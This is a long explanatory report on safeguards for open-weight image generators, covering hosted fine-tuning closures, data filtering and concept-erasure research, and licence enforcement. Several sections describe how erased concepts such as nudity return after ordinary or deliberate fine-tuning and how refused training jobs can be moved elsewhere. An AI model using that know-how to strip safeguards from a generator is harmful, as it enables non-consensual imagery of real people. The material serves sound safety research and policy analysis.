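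| Amazon, Nova Canvas fine-tuning | Image generator | Model shut down 30 September 2026 |
| Adobe, Firefly custom models | Image generator | Open; in beta for individuals and teams |
| OpenAI, vision fine-tuning | Image interpretation | Closed to new customers; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Black Forest Labs, adapter hosting | Open-weight image generator | Public beta |

Black Forest Labs opened its service for its closed [pro] models in January 2025, and customers could fine-tune a model with as few as five images, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs' new API lets users finetune Flux Pro models*. On 3 October, the company announced that the service would close 28 days later, with "No migration path available."

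Amazon launched its fine-tuning service for Nova Canvas in April 2025, according to *Amazon Nova Canvas now supports fine-tuning* (2025), an announcement from AWS, its cloud computing business. Less than a year later, it gave Nova Canvas "Legacy" status, which let customers keep using the models they had trained but not start new fine-tuning jobs. Since 30 September 2026, requests to Nova Canvas have failed unless the customer has a private arrangement, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

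Newer generators have made some fine-tuning unnecessary, because a customer can attach reference pictures to a request instead of training an adapter on them. FLUX 3 Image accepts up to ten. When Google announced the end of Imagen tuning, it recommended Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which it said "supports most use cases that require fine-tuning", according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Amazon may have had a different motive. Business Insider reported that the company was concentrating its resources on a new frontier model, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

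The move to reference pictures doesn't solve the consent problem either, because the provider still can't tell whether the person in the photographs agreed. But it can check the photographs in every request, whereas an adapter can reproduce a person's likeness in later requests that contain no photograph.

Fine-tuning services for interpreting images are lasting a little longer. OpenAI's vision fine-tuning works only with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down that version on 14 January 2027, along with every model customers made from it, including any trained as late as 5 January. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027. In mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Image tuning* still gave instructions for adapting Gemini to tasks such as finding defects in products.

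Adobe has expanded its service while the others closed theirs. It already sold custom models to large organisations, and in March it opened a public beta (Adobe, 2026).

Black Forest Labs customers can now train adapters themselves on the open weights of FLUX.2 [klein], upload the files, and pay the company to run them. They keep the adapter and the base model, so they can move elsewhere if the service closes. The company still sees the requests and the generated pictures, but no longer sees the training images, which would have been its best clue that an adapter was about a particular person. It would have to infer this from the adapter's weights or the generated pictures.

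### On-site training at Civitai

Many people want their own adapters. Kamachee and colleagues cite a figure from Civitai, which reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on its site in 2024, or about 1,200 a day. The figure doesn't show how many of the adapters depict real people or how many were used after training.

Civitai's trainer works like Adobe's until training ends. The images are on Civitai's servers, so the company can inspect them and refuse a job. But the base models are public, so a user can download the finished adapter and run it on their own computer, where Civitai can't control how it is used.

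A user whose job Civitai refuses can also train the adapter elsewhere. AWS publishes instructions for doing this with FLUX.2 [klein] on rented machines and says training takes 15 to 45 minutes. A determined user can therefore get around Civitai's refusal with some time and technical effort. If Adobe refuses, the customer can't adapt Firefly at all, but can still turn to an open model.

### What customers give up

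Adobe's customers own the images they upload and generate, according to its product page. But under Adobe's *PSLT* (2025), its terms for business customers, a custom model works only with Firefly, and Adobe can't supply a copy. OpenAI told customers that their fine-tuned models would remain "entirely under your control", but that control ends when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o. Amazon's custom models were also "managed and stored by AWS", according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. A right to export the adapter wouldn't help much in any of these cases, because the provider would still hold the base model.

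Adobe's terms also limit custom models to internal use. An advertising agency can train one on a client's products and send the client the finished pictures, but it can't let the client use the model. If the client changes agencies, a new model has to be trained.

Customers must also trust the provider with their data. Adobe, Amazon and OpenAI promise not to train their general models on customers' images, although OpenAI may do so if a customer explicitly permits it. Adobe keeps a business customer's training images in an assigned region, but sends some other inputs, such as reference images, to the United States wherever the user is. These terms may satisfy a clothing company, but a hospital that can't let patients' scans leave the building needs a model it can run itself, as does a film crew working without an internet connection.

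For small jobs, using a hosted service is often cheaper than buying a graphics card. OpenAI priced vision fine-tuning at $25 per million tokens, its units of text and image data. At the lowest level of detail an image counts as 85 tokens, so one pass through 100 images costs about 21 cents, plus the accompanying text. Adobe charges 500 credits to train a model and 20 to generate each image, so a customer who makes 1,000 images spends 20,500 credits, 20,000 of them on generation. Someone who makes many images may spend less by running an open model on their own machine.

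The customer's greatest risk is that the service closes. Adobe requires customers to retrain their custom models if it stops supporting the version of Firefly they were built on, and the new model may draw a character slightly differently. A studio planning a five-year animated series would be safer with open weights, even if a hosted generator made slightly better pictures today. It could save the base model and adapter and keep using both after the developer had moved on to newer models, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. If it chooses a hosted service, it should at least keep its own copies of the training images and captions.

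## Safeguards built into the weights

Anyone who runs open weights on their own machines can choose not to run a safety filter with them. Some developers therefore try to build safeguards into the weights, so that there is no separate filter to leave out. They can remove harmful images from the training data, retrain the finished model to suppress a concept, or train it to withstand later retraining.

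A developer who calls such a model safe may be making any of three claims:

- The model doesn't produce the content when asked. Testers can check this by trying many prompts and counting the failures.
- The model lacks the ability to produce it. Prompts can disprove this but can't prove it, because an untried prompt might succeed.
- The model resists attempts to teach it the content. Testers have to retrain the model to find out.

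An image generator that doesn't produce a particular image when prompted may still have learned how to, or be able to learn. A generator trained on no pictures of a particular dog can't draw it, but can learn to from a handful of photographs. Another generator may have learned from thousands of pictures what a naked body looks like and still draw a clothed one whenever a prompt asks for nudity.

### Filtering the training data

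The most direct way to keep an ability out of a model is to remove the relevant pictures before training. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on seven sets of pictures and keeping everything else the same. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing power.

The pictures came from three public collections, mostly of AI-generated images. LlavaGuard, an automatic classifier, marked 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures (1.21%) as unsafe. Its nine categories of unsafe content include hate, violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers either deleted the unsafe pictures, repeated them to raise their share, or drew smaller samples. Each finished model then generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard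 classified the results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Number unsafe | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The share of unsafe pictures in the training set matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a set of 7.94 million and 26.2% in a set of one million. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.21% to zero lowered unsafe output by four points. A filter that misses many unsafe pictures may therefore do little to reduce unsafe output.

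Filtering made no difference on the 1,000 harmless prompts, where 0.5% to 1.5% of each model's pictures were unsafe. Filtering helped most with sexual content and nudity, where a model has to learn what something looks like. Hate and self-harm content showed no clear link to the share of unsafe pictures in the training data, perhaps because such content depends more on how familiar things are combined.

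The exact result at zero contamination depends on the random starting point for training. When the researchers repeated the training with four more starting points, the filtered models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe output. But all five produced less unsafe output than any of the five models trained on the original data, which averaged 21.6% to 22.0%, so the benefit of filtering is fairly certain.

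Friedrich and colleagues found that a model trained without unsafe pictures still made many of them, and they attribute much of this to the text encoder, which other developers had already trained on text from the web. When they trained new image models with different encoders, filtering the training data and using a safer encoder each reduced unsafe output. With ordinary CLIP, filtering lowered the unsafe share from 16.6% to 14.7%. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken its unsafe associations, the share was 13.0% on unfiltered data and 9.6% on filtered data.

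Classifier errors may explain some of the unsafe output that remained after filtering. On a sample of the training pictures, three other classifiers agreed with LlavaGuard only 62% to 70% of the time. A count of zero unsafe pictures therefore means only that LlavaGuard detected none, and the models may have learned from some it missed. Estimates of the unsafe share of the filtered model's output also ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, though all four showed that filtering reduced it.

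Filtering barely changed image quality as measured by FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9, where lower is better. However, the filter had removed only about one picture in eighty, and a stricter one might reduce quality more.

### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Stability AI had already removed adult content from the web images it used to train a full-scale model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai and found 37,075 explicit models built on Stable Diffusion 1.x but only 186 built on 2.x, which they take as evidence that filtering works.

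Most of that 199-fold gap reflects the older versions' greater popularity overall. Kamachee and colleagues report a ratio of explicit to ordinary models of 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies roughly 76,000 ordinary models for 1.x and 930 for 2.x, an 81-fold gap. Relative to ordinary models, explicit models were therefore about two and a half times as common among derivatives of 1.x as among those of 2.x.

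That is a better estimate of the effect of filtering, but still a rough one. It could be too low, because filtering probably caused part of the difference in popularity. Some users said they had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't make explicit pictures. The estimate could also be too high, because people who wanted explicit pictures could stay with 1.x, and few had reason to find out how hard 2.x would be to adapt. The counts therefore don't measure what people could have built with 2.x if they had had no unfiltered alternative.

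The difference was smaller in a direct test by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023). In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, they ran 4,703 prompts from a standard test set through both versions. A nudity detector flagged 796 of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 of those from 2.0. Filtering had cut the number by about half, but 2.0 could still generate nudity.

Researchers disagree about how durable data cleaning is as a safeguard. *HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept removal, calls both data cleaning and external filters "surface-level patches". Friedrich and colleagues consider data cleaning more durable than a filter because users can't delete it from a downloaded model. Kamachee and colleagues likewise argue that it forces people to teach the model explicit content before they can misuse the model.

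A follow-up experiment by Friedrich and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can accidentally undo much of the benefit of filtering. They fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of them unsafe, and unsafe output rose in every model. It rose from 16.6% to 25.3% in the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% in the one trained on the original data, so the advantage from filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general, which also made their unsafe pictures easier to recognise.

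### Removing a concept from a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training, and Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), changes a finished model in 1,000 short training steps. It needs only the name of the concept to erase, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh", and no pictures.

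ESD uses the original model to work out what to unlearn. Write ε₀ for the original model's estimate of the noise in a picture and ε for the estimate of the copy in training. Training pushes the copy towards this target:

ε(x_t, c, t) → ε₀(x_t, t) − η·(ε₀(x_t, c, t) − ε₀(x_t, t))

Each training step works as follows:

1. The copy makes a partly finished picture x_t from a prompt c that names the unwanted concept. The time t indicates how much noise remains.
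2. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, estimates the noise twice. The estimate ε₀(x_t, c, t) uses the prompt and ε₀(x_t, t) doesn't.
3. The difference between the two is what the concept contributes to the picture at that point.
4. The program multiplies this difference by a strength η and subtracts it from the estimate without the prompt. The result is the target.
5. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between its own estimate, ε(x_t, c, t), and the target.

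Suppose the original model estimates one number in the picture as 0.30 without the prompt and 0.50 with it, so the concept contributes 0.20. Generators normally exaggerate this difference. ESD instead subtracts η times the difference from 0.30, which gives a target of 0.10 when η = 1 and −0.30 when η = 3. It trains the weights to produce this target when the prompt asks for the concept, so the prompt steers the picture away from the concept.

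The developer can also choose which weights to change. To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. This suppressed the style when a prompt named the artist and left other styles largely intact. To remove nudity, they changed the other layers instead, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

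On the 4,703 prompts, ESD reduced the number of flagged pictures from 796 to 134. At η = 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% but lowered accuracy by 34%.

Some concepts are also much harder than others to separate from the rest. The researchers removed ten types of object, one at a time, and checked how often a classifier still recognised the removed object in the model's pictures. The rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but pictures of the other nine objects got much worse. It fell only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches, because the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings.

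Later papers extended the method to newer kinds of generator. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) removes concepts from flow-matching models, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) removes several concepts from one model. *Obliviate* (2026) covers autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of starting from noise. It reports the same trade-off as ESD. One of its three models lost a lot of image quality when the removal was strong.

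A removal method may also miss content that its designers didn't think of. Recent generators can write legible words on signs and T-shirts, including slurs. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tested methods designed to suppress explicit scenes or offensive language, and found that the methods damaged harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. SafeCLIP, for example, raised their measure of garbled text by 2.87 points for offensive words and 2.65 for harmless ones. They propose a more targeted method that trains only the layers that draw text, using pairs of pictures that differ by a single word.

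### How removed concepts return

ESD has no filter that users can switch off, and Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users couldn't circumvent it even with access to the weights. But fine-tuning a model often brings removed concepts back, even when the new training pictures are harmless, as Sanghyun Kim and colleagues found with nudity.

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 after fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures it for several methods by giving each model sexual prompts before and after 200 steps of training on harmless pictures.

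The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced sexual content for 36.0% of the prompts. ESD cut this to 6.8%, but harmless fine-tuning raised it to 16.6% with one set of pictures and 22.1% with another. With a later method, AdvUnlearn, the rate started at 1.8% and rose to 10.4% and 29.8%. AdvUnlearn's better result before fine-tuning was therefore a poor indicator of how well it would survive ordinary use.

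These results also suggest that the weights still contained information about explicit images, since harmless pictures can't have taught the models what explicit ones look like. One explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that most removal methods reduce harmful output only at the exact weights the developer releases. Fine-tuning changes those weights slightly, which may greatly increase harmful output.

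Hobbyists who fine-tune a model to teach it a new drawing style can weaken its safeguards without realising it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that this problem also affects companies that offer fine-tuning on their own servers. It proposes putting the safeguard in a separate adapter, which the operator removes during fine-tuning and puts back afterwards. This could work well for a company that controls its server, but on a home computer it would depend on the user choosing to put the adapter back.

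### Training a model to withstand retraining

Newer methods try to increase a safeguard's tamper resistance, the amount of retraining it withstands before it fails. They usually simulate fine-tuning while training the safeguard, measure how much harmful ability returns, and adjust the weights so that less of it does.

Li and colleagues' method, ResAlign, minimises the sum

H(θ) + α·R(θ) + β·(H(θ′) − H(θ))

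θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. H is high when the model is good at making harmful pictures, and R is high when its other pictures differ from the original model's. The last term measures how much harmful ability fine-tuning has restored. α and β set how much each term counts. Because nobody knows how users will fine-tune the model, the program varies the training data, the number of steps and the method, including LoRA, between simulations.

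After ResAlign, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced sexual content for 0.14% of the prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless pictures raised this to 1.9% with one set and 6.9% with the other, far below the figures for ESD and AdvUnlearn. The rate stayed low for up to 500 steps, and the method also worked on SDXL. Users could still teach the model dogs, faces and art styles about as well as before. However, prompts for harmful content or related things can produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures. A gentler version that uses ESD's target avoids this but protects less; its rates after fine-tuning were 8.2% and 11.8%.

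ResAlign is less effective against people who want to undo it. When Li and colleagues mixed explicit images into the fine-tuning data, harmful output rose with the share of explicit images, though it stayed well below that of the other methods. They think perfect resistance may be impossible because diffusion models are good at learning new subjects and can learn explicit content like any other.

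*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) deals with deliberate retraining more directly. Its method alternates between training the model normally on safe pictures and training it on harmful ones to make its estimates worse and push the signals inside the network towards random noise. It targets the internal signals because a model can give bad final answers while its inner layers still hold the information needed for good ones, and retraining could use that information.

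Abdalla and colleagues then tried to teach explicit content to a protected copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps, the model still produced noise or failed pictures, although it could learn a harmless subject. IMMA, an earlier method, also blocked the explicit content, but it damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. The new method worked less well on art styles. It blocked Van Gogh's for about 600 steps, after which the model began to copy its training pictures, though it still couldn't paint a cat in his style on request.

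These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. The test of explicit content used 40 pictures, some for building the protection and the rest for attacking it. Each protected model resisted only one concept, while a developer would want to block many. It is also unclear why a further 1,000 steps of harmless training made the protection stronger, when harmless training weakened most of the methods Li and colleagues tested. Abdalla and colleagues leave that question to future work.

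*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) aims to make harmful retraining also damage the model's ordinary abilities, so that the attacker gets little of use. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it produced 11.3% and 15.2% sexual content after harmless fine-tuning, more than ResAlign did. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reverses leading removal methods and a new method that withstands it better. The new method may do worse against attacks designed by other researchers.

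Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, argue that a claim of tamper resistance should specify the attack and the computing budget. They studied a safeguard for people who add a faint pattern to their photographs to prevent AI editing. They altered Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that attempts to edit such a photograph produce a garbled picture. They then tried to train this behaviour away, measuring the amount of training in epochs, or full passes through the attacker's training pictures.

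Without special preparation, the protection disappeared within one epoch. Simulating a short attack during development didn't help, but simulating a longer one kept the protection working for all 20 epochs of the test. The longer simulation also made the model worse at reproducing ordinary pictures, which would affect every user. The standard measure fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, equivalent to about 3.3 times as much squared error. The researchers describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

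A delay can still be useful if it deters people with little skill or patience. GIFT has been shown to resist 2,500 steps of one kind of training on one model from 2022. Tamper resistance can also hinder legitimate work. For instance, a medical illustrator might be unable to teach accurate anatomy to a model that resists learning nudity.

### What developers test and publish

Black Forest Labs has published one of the more detailed accounts of a commercial developer's safeguards. For FLUX.2, it filtered nudity, pornography and known abuse material out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress what remained. It hired a testing company, Cinder, to try about 3,800 prompts on its five models and on competitors' models. The prompts asked for new images or edits to existing ones, seeking either sexual images of real people made without their consent (NCII) or child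 sexual abuse material. Human reviewers judged the results.

Black Forest Labs reports that the final models failed 77% to 98% less often than earlier versions, and less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. The small [klein] models, which the company expects people to run at home most often, did best. The testers hadn't built the models, which makes these figures more credible, but Black Forest Labs chose and paid them and published the results itself.

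The company gives each model's failure rate only relative to the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can compare models but can't tell how often FLUX.2 fails. If an early version had failed on 50% of the prompts, a 77% reduction would lower that rate to 11.5%, and a 98% reduction would lower it to 1%.

The evaluation also didn't measure what happens after fine-tuning or with adapters. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and says it expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models. That may be right, but AdvUnlearn also did very well until someone fine-tuned it. The FLUX.2 results are good evidence that the models refuse most such requests without modification, but they don't show that the models lack the ability to fulfill them or would resist learning it.

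A chart in Friedrich and colleagues' paper seems to show the opposite, with newer open models tending to produce more unsafe pictures, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the FLUX.2 family and its 2026 competitors. But the chart counts all nine of LlavaGuard's categories, including violence, weapons and self-harm, while Cinder tested only for NCII and child abuse material. Nudity stayed fairly stable, and the steep rise was in self-harm. That is roughly what one would expect if developers had concentrated on sexual content and done less about other harms.

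The two studies also make different comparisons. Cinder compared FLUX.2 with its competitors and its own earlier versions, while the chart compares models from different years. A newer model follows prompts more closely and produces more realistic pictures, so it may respond to a violent prompt with convincing violence where an older one would have produced a blur. FLUX.2 can therefore be much safer than its competitors on NCII and still produce more unsafe pictures overall than a model from 2022.

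Stability AI has published less detail. According to its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, the company filters its training data and adds safety fine-tuning and safety adapters. It tested all its generative models for the ability to make child abuse material and found no problems. Because the law limits more direct tests, it used prompts for adult nudity and sex as a stand-in. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and couldn't produce such material. Without the number of prompts, it is hard to know how much a result of zero means, and the company doesn't mention testing the models after fine-tuning.

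Developers of open video models have mostly said even less. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten popular models and recorded how much information each contained about preventing NCII.

| Topic | Models whose documents mention it | With at least a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning to suppress content | 1 | 1 |
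| Evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| NCII in the licence | 5 | 3 |

None of the ten reported an evaluation after fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all the developers and received one short reply, from the CogVideoX team, which said it had done some filtering and testing but didn't say how much. In its report on Wan 2.1, Alibaba says it scored all its training data for explicit content and filtered it, but it gives no details. The model still became a popular choice for explicit video.

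Developers may do more than they report, and Kamachee and colleagues looked only at English-language documents. But outsiders can't learn which methods work if developers don't describe them. They can't tell, for example, whether Alibaba's filter missed too many pictures or users taught Wan the content afterwards.

Testing a model after harmless fine-tuning would answer part of that question, and it needn't take much compute. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models in about 235 GPU-hours, or 34 per model. A larger model would take longer, but a developer with the resources to train one would also have enough for this test. The test doesn't require anyone to handle illegal material.

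## What a licence can and cannot enforce

Unlike the safeguards in the weights, a licence does not change the model. It works if people choose to obey it or if the developer can enforce it, which requires a legal right that a court will recognise.

### What a developer can own

The inference code is the simplest case. Programmers wrote it, so copyright protects it like other software. But this gives the developer little control over the model, because other people can write their own code to run the same weights.

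Whether copyright also protects the weights is uncertain. Copyright covers what people create, and an automatic training process sets these numbers. A developer could argue that its engineers shaped the result by choosing the data, network structure and training settings. But those choices arguably make up a method, which copyright doesn't protect, and no engineer decided the value of any particular weight. In the United States, the expense of training doesn't strengthen a copyright claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright. The European Union has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but it covers only collections whose items people can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself. British law has long protected some computer-generated works with no human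 author, so the answer may differ between countries.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights on a company's own servers qualify, but they lose this protection when the company publishes them. The company can still keep its training data and methods secret. Trade marks survive publication, but they protect only names and logos. For example, anyone may sell a modified copy of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B as long as they don't use the FLUX name in a way that suggests Black Forest Labs sponsored it.

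A developer can also rely on contract, which binds people who accept its terms even if the developer owns no copyright. The closest precedent is ProCD v. Zeidenberg, a 1996 American case about a telephone directory on CD-ROM. ProCD sold the directory cheaply to consumers under a licence that excluded commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. Copyright didn't protect the listings, but the appeals court enforced the licence against him because he had accepted it. The court added that the contract wouldn't bind someone who found a copy in the street.

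Not all American courts agree. In 2022 a different appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that it couldn't use a contract to get much the same control over copying that copyright would give. A developer whose weights turned out not to be protected by copyright could face the same objection.

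### Five licences compared

Suppose a greeting-card company in Lyon, with revenue of $2 million a year, wants to run an image model on its own computers and sell cards featuring the pictures it makes. Its rights to do so depend heavily on which model it picks.

| Licence | Commercial use | Prohibited uses | Training another model on the outputs | How the licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Free | None listed | Allowed | The developer can't revoke it |
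| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1) | Free | A list that includes harassment and exploiting minors | Allowed, but an imitation inherits the restrictions | On breach |
| Stability AI Community License | Free up to $1 million in annual revenue | Those in Stability AI's use policy | Not for a new foundation model | On breach, or when revenue passes the limit |
| FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | Needs a paid licence | Military use, surveillance, biometric processing, unlawful content and more | Not for a competing model | On breach, or whenever the developer gives notice |
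| Tencent Hunyuan Community License | Free, except for companies with over 100 million monthly users | A long list, plus any use in the EU, the UK or South Korea | Not for other AI models | On breach |

Apache 2.0 gives the company the most freedom, letting it run, alter and resell a model such as the first Qwen-Image if it keeps the legal notices and marks the files it has changed. Under the only penalty clause, a user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent part of the licence.

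Stable Diffusion's original research licence barred recipients from distributing the weights without the authors' consent. One of those authors, Esser, replaced it in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* with OpenRAIL-M, which allows redistribution and commercial use but bans certain purposes. According to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion can release the result under a different licence but must keep the restrictions. The licence also counts a separate model as a derivative if someone trained it on images generated by Stable Diffusion to make it perform similarly. OpenRAIL-M doesn't explicitly ban non-consensual intimate imagery, but its clauses on harassment and breaking the law cover much of it.

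The Lyon company earns too much to use Stability AI's newer licence. According to the clause reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, commercial users must register, and the licence ends on the date their annual revenue passes $1 million, even if none of it comes from the model. The company would have to request another licence, which Stability AI can refuse. A smaller firm that built its product on the free version could lose its rights because revenue from an unrelated part of the business pushed it over the limit.

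The company would have to pay from the start to use a model under the FLUX Non-Commercial License. The licence covers hobbies, research, charitable work and testing by businesses. It also requires users to run a content filter or review the pictures before sharing them. The licence is unclear about commercial use of the pictures. Black Forest Labs claims no ownership of them and permits their use "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)", except where the licence prohibits it. Yet the restrictions ban commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". A hobbyist who sells a poster could rely on the first clause but might still breach the second. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, which would favour the hobbyist.

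Tencent's licence would give the Lyon company no rights, because it excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent probably excluded them to avoid their AI regulations. The limit also applies to images the model generates, so an American studio that made a film poster with HunyuanImage-2.1 would breach the licence by displaying the poster in Paris. The downloaded files do not check where the user is.

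### Why FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and 9B have different terms

Black Forest Labs released two sizes of FLUX.2 [klein] together, one with 4 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 and one with 9 billion under its non-commercial licence. Both had the same kinds of safety training and outside tests. The company approved both releases based on those tests, so a difference in measured risk doesn't explain the different licences.

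The commercial explanation is more convincing. The launch announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, describes the 9B model as the "flagship small model" and the 4B as the company's most accessible one, intended for local development and small devices. The company also sells the base version of the 9B in a package for software businesses, listed in its *Frontier models you can customize*. If the 9B were under Apache 2.0, those businesses could use it without paying. The free 4B attracts developers who may later pay for a larger model.

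The difference in licence also changes what Black Forest Labs can demand on safety. Users of the 9B must filter or review its pictures. The company only encourages users of the 4B to do so, according to the model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*. The card states that the model "may not be used" for harassment, intimate images without consent and several other purposes, but adds that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. The 4B's licence, Apache 2.0, has no such bans, so someone who used the model for harassment might break the law without breaching the licence.

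This is an odd result if the aim is to limit misuse at home, because the 4B model carries fewer obligations even though it needs less memory and so more people can run it. Black Forest Labs says it puts its "most capable" open models under enforceable licences. Those models are also the more commercially valuable ones, and the people most likely to misuse a small model on a home computer can choose the one without restrictions.

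### Enforcing a licence against a company and a home user

Black Forest Labs calls the licences on its most capable open models "enforceable", but Kamachee and colleagues, writing about intimate images made with Stable Diffusion, call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. A licence controls a particular user only if the developer has a valid right, the right binds that user, the developer can detect a breach, and the remedy is worth the effort. These conditions apply quite differently to the Lyon company, if it used the 9B without paying, and to an anonymous person who used the same model at home to make an intimate image of someone they know.

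Sonar, a software company, describes OpenRAIL-M and similar licences as attempts to enforce ethical obligations through copyright, but it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. Even if it does, breaking a licence term doesn't always infringe it. In 2008 an American appeals court let the author of free model-railway software bring a copyright claim against someone who had ignored the licence's attribution terms. But in 2010 another court, in a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright controls, such as copying or altering the work. A ban on unlicensed redistribution would probably pass that test. A ban on using the model's images to harass people might not, which would leave the developer with an ordinary contract claim.

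The contract is easy to prove against the company if an employee accepted the terms on Hugging Face to download the 9B. The home user may have accepted them too, perhaps under a false name, or may have got the file from a friend. Black Forest Labs tries to cover the second case by requiring anyone who passes on the model to include the licence, which grants rights directly from Black Forest Labs to each recipient. One user's re-upload of the 9B to Hugging Face does include the full text. A recipient who never saw the licence isn't bound by it as a contract, like someone who found ProCD's disc in the street, but still needs permission to copy the weights if they have copyright.

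Businesses that resell access can bind their customers more reliably. Invoke, which runs image software online, licenses FLUX.1 [dev] from Black Forest Labs. Its paying customers must accept the extra terms in Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025). Invoke knows who these customers are and can end their access.

Breaches are also easier to detect when the user is a company. Its cards are on public sale, its staff know which model it uses, and a dismissed employee or a buyer checking its accounts may report the problem. Detection is still far from certain, because a printed card doesn't reveal which model made the picture. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require paying customers to supply data such as the number of images they generate, and allow Black Forest Labs to make them install tracking software. Black Forest Labs doesn't get comparable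 data on a home user, who can work offline and show the picture to nobody. The home user can even satisfy the licence's review requirement by looking at each picture, since the licence doesn't require an independent reviewer.

The remedies widen the gap. In September 2025 a self-hosted licence cost $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each additional image, according to Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025). An unlicensed company that stayed within the allowance would have saved about $12,000 a year, much less than a lawsuit costs. But the developer rarely needs to sue. A company with customers, investors and a bank account has good reason to settle after one letter, and most will buy the licence before receiving a letter because their lawyers tell them to.

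The paid licence also gives Black Forest Labs back some of the control it loses by publishing weights. If it withdraws a model, existing customers can usually keep using the model while they pay, but they must delete it and anything they made from it if Black Forest Labs tells them to. This recall depends on customers' cooperation, but a customer that has signed a contract and reports its usage will probably cooperate.

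A court could order the home user to do the same, but first someone would have to identify them. The developer has no lost licence fee to recover, because a hobbyist doesn't owe one. Black Forest Labs can terminate the licence, but the program will still run. OpenRAIL-M reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer has no remote connection to a model running offline. BigScience, the research project behind a closely related licence, argues that such terms still deter people because the developer could always enforce them. It concedes that they might not be enough, and that the developer decides whether to act. A contract probably won't deter someone already willing to commit a crime.

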